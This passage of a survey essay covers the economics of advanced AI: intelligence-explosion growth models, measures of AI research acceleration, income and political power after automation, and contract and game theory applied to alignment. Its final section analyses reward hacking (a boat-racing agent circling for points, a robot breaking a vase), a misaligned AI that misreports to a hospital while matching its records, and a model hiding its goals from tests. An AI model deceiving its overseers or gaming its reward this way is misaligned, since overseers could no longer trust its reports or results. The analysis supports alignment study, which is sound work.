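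The reply is that the human part of research may keep shrinking until it disappears. William Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, used aeroplane pilots to show why removing the last human is different. Labour productivity doubles when a plane needs one pilot instead of two, but becomes infinite when it needs none. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this idea into a growth model with two kinds of AI progress. More efficient AI does more research per chip, while more capable AI reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. When every task is necessary, the tasks left to humans limit the gains from efficiency alone, so a lasting acceleration also depends on capability.

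That model deliberately leaves out a bottleneck that would remain even with no humans in the laboratory. AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a software-only explosion has to happen with the chips that already exist. Its prospects depend on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power. Let K be the computing power available for experiments and L the amount of research labour, whether human or AI. With equal weights, the usual formula is

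S = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Suppose both start at 1, and AI then increases research labour a hundredfold while the chips stay the same. If σ is 2, research effort rises about thirtyfold. If σ is 1, where the formula becomes √(KL), it rises tenfold. If σ is 0.5, it rises by a factor of 1.98, and no number of additional researchers could bring it above 2.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how this changes the growth condition. If σ is above 1, an explosion still requires only that λ exceed β. If σ is exactly 1, labour counts only in proportion to its weight, so with equal weights λ/2 must exceed β. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning ideas get easier to find as software improves. A constant team of humans would then set off an explosion without any AI researchers, which Whitfill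 and Wu consider fairly implausible.

They then tried to estimate σ from records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that time. If companies responded by using far more computing power per employee, computing and researchers are good substitutes. This method gave an estimate of 2.58, which means that a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of computing raises computing power per employee by about 26%.

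But results from tiny models may not hold for the largest ones, which have grown enormously. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis, assuming that researchers need experiments close to the size of the leading models. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers contribute nothing unless they also get extra experiments.

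The data are too weak to show which of the two versions is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing. They assumed that every company spent a third as much on it as on training in every year, because a press report had given that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate by the research group Epoch AI that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs only 10%. The estimates would be unaffected if the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor throughout, but a large change in the true ratio over the decade could make both unreliable.

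People who expect an explosion reply that careful thought can replace experiments. Better researchers choose more informative tests and can predict from a small model how an idea will work on a large one. Whitfill and Wu's second version holds this skill constant. If AI researchers kept getting better at it, they could learn more and more from a fixed stock of chips.

Training needs computing power too. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whom Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that algorithms for the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. Some of the gains therefore help only companies that keep building bigger models, and would stop if the supply of chips stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that companies expected more chips and so had little reason to look for algorithms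 that work well without more of them. If chips became scarce, companies might look for such algorithms and find them. This hasn't been tested, because the leading companies have never had to work for long with a fixed supply.

### From the laboratory to the economy

Growth theorists also asked whether growth could explode across the whole economy. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) explains why standard growth models imply that it could. People can reinvest output in machines and buildings, but they cannot use it to make more workers. AI that can substitute for workers removes this limit. Doubling both machines and AI workers doubles output even without new ideas. The larger workforce also finds new ideas, so output more than doubles, leaving more to reinvest in the next round.

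Nordhaus looked for signs of this in US data. He defined a singularity as economic growth of more than 20% a year and asked which trends should precede it. Productivity growth should be rising, but it had slowed to about 1% a year between 2000 and 2014. The amount of capital per unit of output should be rising faster and faster, but it wasn't. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour should be above 1, but the evidence put it too close to 1 to tell. Two signs were weakly positive. Capital's share of national income was rising by about half a percentage point a year, and information technology made up a growing part of the capital stock. In his simulations, growth takes off when capital receives about 80% of income, which would happen around 2100 on the existing trend.

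His tests are good evidence that the American economy was not approaching a singularity in 2015, but they would give little warning of an explosion that began in software. Extending a trend in a straight line also assumes that no feedback loop will change it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI find better algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Progress in narrow capabilities could accelerate inside a few companies for some time while national statistics hardly changed.

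Faster progress in software does not necessarily speed up everything else. Charles Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, considers it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will accelerate economic growth, but expects "weak links" to slow the acceleration. People have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as they did in the 1970s, but are nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

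*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Korinek and colleagues, 2026) combines the two levels. In its model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns, even if neither does so alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a loop needs a strength of 1 to sustain itself and the software loop reaches 0.7. Spending AI's earnings on more chips and data for training might add 0.2, and also spending them on more chips for experiments and for running AI researchers might add another 0.2. The total would then be 1.1, which is enough for growth to accelerate.

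In a simple simulation that follows current trends in AI, complete automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. Davidson and colleagues answer the bottleneck objection by arguing that the result holds if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. This is logically right, but it leaves open how fast that will happen. The six years also start from complete automation of software research, which has not happened yet. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) of Epoch AI answers "No" based on early evidence.

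Loops that run through the physical economy also need factories, power stations and public consent. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Yet some economists expect more from these loops than from research alone. Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up the transformation but might not cause it. The research organisation Forethought gives rough odds of 50% that the software loop alone could sustain accelerating progress, 65% for improvements in chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These odds are judgements, but their order makes sense because each successive loop relaxes a constraint on the previous one.

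### What the newest measurements can settle

Cunningham and colleagues also applied the growth condition to recent data. Because AI does only part of the research today, they could not assume that research effort grows at the same rate as the software improves. They asked how much more research gets done when AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Across past models, tripling training compute, or using it three times as efficiently, was associated with a gain of about seven points. With λ/β equal to 1, acceleration sustains itself if each point raises research effort by at least 15%.

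The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since the company released its first coding agent in February 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so the average gain was 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very probably overestimated the benefit. But they also think the effect of each point has been growing, so an average over the whole period may understate the current effect.

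The 15% threshold depends on how fast algorithms improve, and estimates vary widely. The 15% is based on a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues of a threefold gain each year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues put the gain at about sixfold. In February 2026, Ho estimated a tenfold gain for all stages of training together. The table applies the formula to each estimate, assuming that research effort triples every year.

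| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Implied λ/β | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, largest scales) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) | 1.63 | 9% |
| 10-fold (Ho, February 2026) | 2.10 | 7% |

The survey's 9% is almost exactly at the threshold with the sixfold figure and above it with the tenfold figure. So the finding that AI progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. But the thresholds could just as easily be too low. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort has more than tripled each year, λ/β is lower than the table shows and the thresholds are higher.

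Measurements from inside the companies would help, and Anthropic's chief science officer published one in December 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models were typically too high. Outsiders usually attribute to algorithms whatever improvement the growth in computing power cannot explain. If they have increasingly overestimated computing power, they have underestimated algorithmic progress, and the lower rows of the table become more plausible. But Kaplan's statement does not show that algorithms would keep improving without more chips, because researchers found the past improvements by running experiments on a growing supply of chips. He still calls computing power "perhaps the most important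 resource" for AI research.

Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) comes closer to the question of substitution by measuring how well AI chooses experiments on eight open-ended research problems. The model under test designed each experiment and interpreted the result, while the same coding agent always carried out the work, so skill at coding could not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The best human attempt used 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 needed to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

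This supports the reply that thinking can replace experiments. If the result held throughout AI research, better choices would help as much as doubling the chips for experiments every three months. But 40 hours on one chip is tiny compared with the near-frontier experiments in Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic version, so the study cannot show whether the skill carries over to them. The problems were also set in advance, and choosing them is a large part of research. The quality of the models' final results showed no recent speed-up. The models may be reaching good solutions sooner without finding much better ones, which would fit a growth spurt better than an explosion.

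Cunningham and colleagues asked for randomised trials that measure what a more capable model adds to researchers' productivity. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot of this kind. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That is about 15% per point if the two models are four points apart on the index, or about 7% if they are eight points apart. The pilot tested only one task, which is easy to check, and research as a whole would gain less.

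Studies of whole companies avoid that problem but have trouble separating causes. According to METR's analysis, reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast in autumn 2026 as a year earlier. A company with more staff and chips could speed up without a self-sustaining loop. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so readers cannot check how METR weighed these factors.

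Faster progress can also come from a single new method. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On its own index, Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024, almost a year before Anthropic released its coding agent, so it is unlikely that AI systems doing research caused the acceleration.

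Companies already hold much of the missing data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research AI performs and how the company divides its computing power. Similar figures from several companies, repeated over time, would show how fast research effort is growing, which is an assumption in the table above. To estimate σ, Cunningham and colleagues would ideally have companies randomly vary the amounts of labour and computing power they give research teams. Because that would be expensive, they also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

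## The future role of humans: income, power and purpose when labour is no longer needed

If AI systems did all the research and then most other work, people would face three separate questions: how to get an income, how to keep political power, and what to do with their lives. A citizen of an oil-rich monarchy may have a comfortable income but no vote, and a lottery winner in a democracy may have both and still feel useless. Income is a question for economists and for tax and company lawyers. Political scientists, sociologists and historians study how people gain and lose power, and psychologists and philosophers study purpose.

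### Income

In *We Won’t be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) shows that wages need not fall to zero once machines can do everything. He assumes that AI can do every kind of work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. But the supply is finite at any given moment, and a chip that is doing a bookkeeper's work cannot do anything else at the same time. Human work therefore still has value because it frees computing power for other uses, and an hour of it is worth at most the computing power it saves.

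Suppose $20 of computing can replace an hour of bookkeeping. No employer will pay a bookkeeper more than $20 an hour, because the machine is cheaper. If bookkeepers earn $15 and there is more work than they can do, employers compete for them until the wage reaches $20. If there are enough bookkeepers to do all the work anyone wants, the wage can stay at $15, and machines don't replace them.

The same example shows how the labour share can tend to zero while wages do not. A hundred bookkeepers at $20 an hour earn $2,000 an hour between them. If machines also earn $2,000, the labour share is 50%. After a hundredfold increase in computing power, the machines earn $200,000 and the bookkeepers still earn $2,000, so the labour share is about 1%, although nobody's wage has fallen.

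If better software halves the computing needed for every kind of work, the $20 limit falls to $10, but everything the machines produce also costs half as much, so the bookkeepers can buy what they could before. They are worse off only if machines improve faster at bookkeeping than at other work.

Restrepo expects machines to take over all "bottleneck" work, such as energy production and science, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing. People may keep some "supplementary" work, such as crafts and hospitality. Fortune (2026) reported this as a finding that most human work won't be automated, but Restrepo writes only that much of it "may never be automated". In his account, firms would leave this work to people because it pays too little to justify using computing power.

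Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If a small group of them moved to a zone without AI and produced goods the old way, they would earn their old wages. A competitive market puts people where they add most to output, so those who stay outside the zone must earn at least as much on average. The argument fails if the zone needs land or energy that AI companies also want, because those companies would drive up the price. He replies that wages and land rents together would still rise and that people own the land, but many people own no land and would not receive those rents.

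A higher total does not protect each worker either. The economist Betsey Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, notes that output per head in Britain rose between 1760 and 1840 while real wages hardly grew. In Restrepo's model, machines take over gradually if chips are scarce, but if chips are plentiful and only the right algorithm is missing, its discovery can suddenly cut the wage for a skill.

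The model does not predict when any of this would happen. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers managed about 10^21 in 2023, the equivalent of 1,000 to 100,000 brains. To match eight billion people, computing power would have to grow between 80,000-fold and 8-million-fold. That would take 10 to 15 years if it tripled annually, or 33 to 46 years if it doubled every two years. Brain comparisons are a crude guide to how much computing a job needs.

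Shrinking wages are also a problem for governments, because they rely heavily on taxing work. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) work out what governments could tax instead. They favour taxing consumption as long as people still consume most of what the economy produces. Such a tax raises money from people's spending whatever the source of their income, and it does not discourage saving if the rate stays constant. They would tax a household that pays for a cleaning robot's services, but not a factory's robots or a company's chips, because taxing those discourages investment.

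Later, AI systems might use a growing share of resources for their own purposes, and a tax on human spending would then miss much of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood would tax the AI systems' capital directly. They compare setting the rate to deciding how much to harvest from a growing stock, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest version, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at about 4% a year. If people are less willing to postpone consumption and the capital earns 20% a year, the best rate is about 11%. At that return, the capital would still grow by about 15% a year with the 4% tax and 7% with the 11% tax.

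A contract could share the gains without waiting for a tax. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to donate much of any extremely large profits. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Windfall clause* credits the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer, and his co-authors developed it into something a company could sign. In a shorter conference paper, they limited the promise to profits that a company could not earn without "fundamental, economically transformative breakthroughs" in AI.

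Directors of an American company have legal duties to its shareholders, so they cannot simply give away its money. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that directors may still sign because the promise has a low expected cost and brings goodwill, recruits and lower political risk. For example, a 1% chance of owing $100 billion has an expected cost of $1 billion. At a 50% chance, the expected cost is $50 billion, and the legal case for signing is much weaker. So companies can sign most easily while huge profits still look unlikely.

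Korinek and Lockwood include windfall clauses and public funds that own shares in AI companies among the measures to take before labour loses its value. But governments may not prepare in time. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, notes that earlier innovations such as the income tax and the welfare state sometimes came late.

Researchers can now measure how much computing it takes to replace an hour of a given kind of work, or study how a tax on chips affects investment. But the harvest rate depends on how much weight people give to the future, and economists have no special authority to choose it. They also can't use a model to settle who should get the money. National taxes benefit the countries that can tax AI companies, whereas Anna Yelizarova of the Windfall Trust proposes a "global dividend", according to Project Liberty's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab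 Releases “The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2”*.

### Political power

All of these schemes assume that somebody powerful will keep paying people who have no work to sell. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this is far from certain. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But institutions also serve people because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs soldiers cannot treat their families too badly. If AI does the work, these reasons disappear. Deliberate influence weakens too, since a strike has no effect if nobody needs the strikers.

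This can happen without any AI system seizing power. A company that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that lets faster machines decide, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. Companies that profit from the change can spend their gains on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which makes the change harder for voters to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues think people might live well for a long time while directing less and less of the economy. In the worst case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until necessities become unaffordable. The scarcity of land and energy also undermines Restrepo's argument about total wages.

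The argument relies on political science, especially the study of "rentier states", whose governments get much of their income from sources such as oil rather than taxes. These governments depend less on taxpayers and can more easily ignore them. This outcome is not inevitable, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. However, Norway still needed its people to work, and there is no example of a country whose government needed neither its citizens' taxes nor their labour.

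Redistribution could even make the political problem worse. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people will depend on the state when it no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden of supporting people from the economy to the state, even as the state's own reasons for supporting them weaken.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes, objects that people would still own the capital. If AI systems earn wages, governments can tax them; otherwise, all income goes to human owners. The critic accepts that power could end up in a few hands, but doubts that everyone would lose it. The heads of the leading governments and AI companies are few enough to coordinate, and if alignment works, they will have truthful AI advisers to warn them. A gradual problem also leaves time to respond. The critic guesses that all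 humans losing power despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a post about earlier conversations on the subject, one of the paper's authors complains that people keep passing the problem from one institution to another. They expect the state to fix the economy and culture to fix the state, although all three would need people less. The author also doubts that future aligned AI will solve the problem, because powerful companies or governments will probably build it after weaker AI has already changed their goals.

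The argument about institutions also weakens the critic's point about ownership. Shares have value only while courts and police enforce the owner's rights, so shareholders also depend on a state that may not need them. The argument is less convincing when applied to the people who control the state. Its most plausible version is therefore that most people lose influence to a small group, which the critic also considers a real risk. Kulveit and colleagues find it harder to show that this group would lose control too.

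*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes an earlier step, the assumption that AI progress will continue unhindered. Society can obstruct a technology, as local opposition to American data centres has already shown. But people have the most power to object while employers and governments still need them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people who wait for the problem to become obvious will have lost some of that power.

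Much of this dispute is open to research. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much money these systems spend without supervision. Historians and political scientists could study how governments treated citizens they no longer needed as soldiers or taxpayers. Few specialists work on these questions. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* gives a rough guess that fewer than ten economists take the problem seriously.

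Such research could show whether people were losing influence, but not how much that would matter if the machines governed well. The critic thinks refusing to hand decisions to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because it might be less selfish and more competent than people. Kulveit and colleagues think humanity would suffer an enormous loss if it could no longer direct resources to the ends it chooses, even if living standards did not fall. They disagree partly about how much self-government is worth for its own sake, and no expert can settle that question.

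### Purpose

Restrepo ends his paper by arguing that people would also lose their importance to the economy. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but he writes that "In the AGI world, we would not be missed."

Stevenson, a former chief economist of the US Labor Department, studies how people might cope with this. Agrawal and colleagues summarise her framework as three phases: "job transformation, economic restructuring, and existential reimagining". In the last phase, people have to rethink what gives their lives value.

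She draws a historical comparison with housework. Washing machines, vacuum cleaners and processed food removed millions of hours of hard labour, but at first this did not free time, because families came to expect cleaner houses and more elaborate meals. In 1965 American mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework, more than mothers and fathers together did half a century later. Many women then stayed busy but no longer felt that the work had much point, which Stevenson calls a "meaning gap". Betty Friedan described their unhappiness in 1963 and urged women to find purpose in education, public life, creative work and paid jobs. By the end of the century, the share of women in the labour force had risen from under a third to 60%.

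Stevenson expects AI to follow a similar course in offices, raising output and standards before it frees up any time. The comparison is convincing for this early period, but less so for a world that needs nobody's labour. Women who left housework could move into a growing number of paid jobs, which gave them an income, colleagues and status. If AI does the paid work too, people who leave it will have nothing equivalent to move into. Stevenson's answer is for societies to give more recognition to roles such as parent, neighbour, mentor and volunteer.

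New roles may not make people happier either. American women's reported well-being fell while their opportunities grew. In *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, the economist Ioana Marinescu suggests that this happened because new social norms required women to succeed both at work and at home.

Money would solve only part of the problem. Stevenson shows that life satisfaction rises with income, although each extra dollar adds less. But in a survey of 132 countries, people in poorer ones were more likely to say their lives had an important purpose. Marinescu infers that something in rich countries must undermine meaning. The psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener, however, found that the difference disappears after accounting for religion, so income itself may do no harm.

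In 2024 the Japanese government began asking people how much *ikigai* (what makes life worth living) they feel. Reported ikigai rose only slightly with income and was more closely related to volunteering and community life. This supports Stevenson's emphasis on unpaid roles, though people who already have a sense of purpose may be more likely to volunteer.

The evidence on unemployment is more worrying. Marinescu cites a study by Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter that found losing a job significantly raises the risk of death. But people who lose their jobs today also lose income and standing, while most people around them keep working. If nobody's work were needed and everyone had an income, being without a job would carry less shame. Studies of unemployment therefore probably overstate the harm of not working in such a world, though they cannot show by how much.

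Retirement gives a more encouraging picture. According to research that Stevenson cites, workers on lower incomes feel a greater sense of purpose after they retire. Some may be glad to leave a bad job. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in jobs that were easier to automate tended to be less satisfied with them, at least in data from before generative AI. But retired people can look back on decades in which others needed them, so studies of retirement probably make a life without work look easier than it would be for young people who have never been needed.

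Extra leisure does not automatically bring people together. Americans' leisure time rose markedly between the mid-1960s and the early 2000s. Yet the time they spent with friends fell from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 in 2020, mostly before the pandemic. Stevenson argues that it also matters whether people are free at the same time. Weekends and school holidays give people shared free time because work and school follow a common timetable, and a society without jobs would need another way to coordinate it.

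Marinescu also cites a randomised trial of guaranteed income as evidence that more money does not necessarily improve well-being in the long run. But the payments were temporary, and the recipients still lived in a society organised around work. Researchers could learn more by paying everyone in a town for many years, or by testing which activities help people who have stopped working. Neither study would reproduce a world where people know their labour is not needed anywhere.

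Psychologists can measure whether people without work feel useful, but whether that feeling is enough is a philosophical question. Marinescu draws on the philosopher John Danaher, who worries that automation would cut the link between what people do and what happens in the world, and leave them fewer chances to contribute something of value to others. Someone who tends a garden or visits a lonely neighbour might still have both, depending on whether a contribution can be valuable when it isn't necessary and a machine could have done it better.

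Korinek and Lockwood discuss whether governments should pay benefits only to people who work, even after work has lost most of its economic value. They cite a result by Korinek and Megan Juelfs that this makes sense only if work benefits people in ways they fail to take into account. Researchers could test whether people underestimate these benefits by comparing how they expect to feel after giving up work with how they actually feel a few years later. If they do, voters would still have to decide whether a government may push people, for their own good, into work that nobody needs.

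## Making AI systems behave: what contract theory, game theory and law added to alignment research

Economists and lawyers have also worked on the technical problem of alignment, which resembles a problem between people. An employer, for example, cannot foresee every situation an employee will face or watch everything the employee does, but still needs the work done properly. Contract theory, game theory and law draw on centuries of experience with this problem, but only with human agents.

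### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Many AI systems learn from a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does in each situation. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI trained a system on a boat-racing game, using the game's points as the reward. The system learned to score highly by circling around targets on the course, and it never finished the race.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares mistakes in reward functions to gaps in contracts. Dylan Hadfield-Menell is a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield trained in both economics and law. Even a simple contract is usually incomplete. An order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200 seems clear, but it does not cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Contracts have such gaps for much the same reasons that reward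 functions go wrong.

| Why contracts have gaps | Why reward functions have gaps |
|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every situation | Designers overlook side effects |
| Working out and drafting more terms is expensive | Engineering a fuller reward is expensive |
| A court could not observe or verify some things | No known technique can teach some goals |
| The parties plan to renegotiate later | Designers plan to revise the reward later |
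| The parties expect a court to settle disputes | Designers leave some decisions to a third party |
| One side keeps quiet to gain an advantage | Designers deliberately withhold information from the system, or an advanced system withholds it to protect its current reward |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should look for the incomplete reward that does the least damage. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that paying teachers a fixed salary can be better than rewarding them for test scores, because a bonus would draw their effort away from things that are harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving. Similarly, designers of a self-driving car can easily reward speed but find it hard to reward consideration for other drivers, so they may get better driving by rewarding speed less than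 they could.

Another idea from economics is to sell the firm to its manager, who then bears the full consequences of decisions that no contract covers. For an AI system that labels photographs on a social network, the equivalent would be a reward that also depends on the network's size, advertising income and press coverage. Google's software once labelled Black people as gorillas, which probably harmed the company on all such measures. But these measures track the company's interests, which may differ from the public's.

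In *Interview with Gillian Hadfield*, Patel (2025) raised an objection that a machine learning researcher might make, that the boat race was just a badly chosen reward and the designers could have fixed it by rewarding the system for winning. Hadfield replied that economists used to say the same about bad contracts, until they accepted that nobody can design a perfect one. She also thinks a boat that fails to race is the easy case, because nobody would buy it, and that it is harder to notice and correct a system that satisfies its owner at other people's expense.

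### The robot and the vase

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When it starts work, a vase is in its path. Suppose the robot gets one point per box and can carry 20 boxes an hour by going straight ahead, or 19 by going around the vase. It loses no points for breaking the vase, so it goes straight ahead and breaks it to earn one extra point an hour.

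A person paid a dollar per box would walk around the vase, even though the contract doesn't mention vases either. Breaking it would earn them an extra dollar, but the employer might demand compensation or fire them, and they might feel ashamed. Lawyers would say the contract contains an implied term against breaking things. Courts and social norms supply such terms, and both sides rely on them when they sign.

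Adding vases to the robot's reward would not solve the problem, because the right behaviour depends on the circumstances. If the boxes contain equipment that doctors urgently need for injured patients, the robot should probably break the vase, though perhaps not if the patients regard it as sacred. Designers could never list every case, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest building systems that can predict how a community would judge an action and treat its disapproval as a penalty. This differs from learning what a user prefers, since a user may not care about a neighbour's vase.

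Hadfield has since built a research programme around this ability, which she calls normative competence. People can enter almost any new setting and work out the rules by watching how others behave and looking to what she calls classification institutions, such as village elders and courts, which decide what counts as acceptable. Hadfield explains in *Current Research* that training a model on a fixed set of norms has inherent limits, because norms vary and change.

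The comparison with human contracts fails at enforcement. A court can take money from someone who breaks an agreement, and other people can refuse to hire them. A machine has no money or career to lose, so these penalties give it no reason to behave differently. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that such penalties seem hard to transfer to AI, and propose an artificial version of guilt instead. The system would lose reward whenever it predicted that people would judge its action to be wrong. But designers can get this penalty wrong too, because it is part of the reward function. If the prediction is poor or the penalty too small, the system will still cause harm. The advantage is that designers would have to get one general ability right, predicting people's judgments, instead of an endless list of cases.

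### Hidden information and hidden actions

The robot in this example is not trying to deceive anyone, but economists' work on the principal-agent problem usually concerns agents who might be. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the problem's two standard forms to AI. In adverse selection, the agent has relevant information about itself that the principal lacks when hiring it. A developer faces this problem if a model behaves well in tests but has goals that the tests do not reveal. In moral hazard, the principal cannot see what the agent does after being hired, as when a programming agent writes more code than anyone can read.

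Economists call the principal's losses from such problems "agency rents". According to *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, the economist Robin Hanson has argued that the safety researcher Paul Christiano's scenario of AI catastrophe is essentially an agency problem. If so, economists can assess it by asking how large agency rents could become. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* describes the extreme case, in which the agent is so much more intelligent than the principal that the principal gets nothing. Experience with human agents is a weak guide to that case, because even an expert who knows far more than a client is roughly as intelligent as other people who can check the work.

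One remedy is signalling. In Michael Spence's 1973 model, employers can identify able workers by their education if education is sufficiently harder for less able ones. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that how readily an AI system asks for human input might similarly signal that it is well aligned. Human correction is a greater setback for a badly aligned system, because it moves the system further from its own goal. But such a system could ask about harmless decisions and not about important ones, so designers would have to check what it asks about as well as how often it asks.

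Another remedy is to limit what the AI can influence. In *Friend or Foe*, the economists Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study a hospital that uses an AI system without knowing whether it is aligned. The hospital knows that 40% of its patients need a risky treatment, but not which ones. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. Without AI, the hospital does best by treating nobody, since treating everyone would give an average value of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

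Now suppose the hospital gives the AI one more fact about each patient, which divides them into groups of 40% and 60%, and the AI reports how many in each group need treatment. In the best case, everyone in the smaller group needs it and the AI says so, which is worth 0.4. In the worst case, the same patients need treatment, but the AI reports that nobody in the smaller group does and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the lie agrees with the hospital's records. The hospital then treats the larger group, none of whom need it, for a loss of 0.6.

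The hospital can protect itself by choosing a fact that singles out fewer patients. Suppose 25% of patients need treatment and the fact identifies a group of 1%. A misaligned AI can then cause the hospital to mistreat at most that 1%. It cannot get the other 99% treated, because the hospital treats a group only if at least half of it seems to need treatment, and half of 99% is more than the 25% who need it. But an aligned AI can also help at most 1% of patients.

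In this basic version, every patient the AI might help is also one it might harm. A hospital that gives more weight to the best case should let the AI single out the full 25%, and one that gives more weight to the worst case should tell it nothing. A compromise can be better if the hospital can also limit how much the extra facts could reveal. It should then choose facts that can prove a patient needs treatment but can never prove that a patient doesn't. If the hospital gives the two cases equal weight, it should let the AI single out about 13% of patients, according to Fudenberg and Liang's formula.

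These results assume that the AI is either perfectly aligned or wants the exact opposite of what the hospital wants. Most people who worry about misalignment expect something in between, such as an AI that pursues a goal of its own and harms people as a side effect. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment and repeated decisions to future research. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) considers moderately misaligned systems and compares them to financial advisers whose fees clients would rather not pay. Delegating certain kinds of problem to such a system can be rational if its accuracy, or its ability to do things people cannot, makes up for its different goals.

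Fudenberg and Liang also discuss a 2024 model by Chen and colleagues in which developers mix tests with real tasks. If there are enough tests and the AI can never tell them from real tasks, a misaligned system either reveals its misalignment or behaves well all the time to avoid detection. The developers benefit in both cases.

### The Alignment Project's questions for economists

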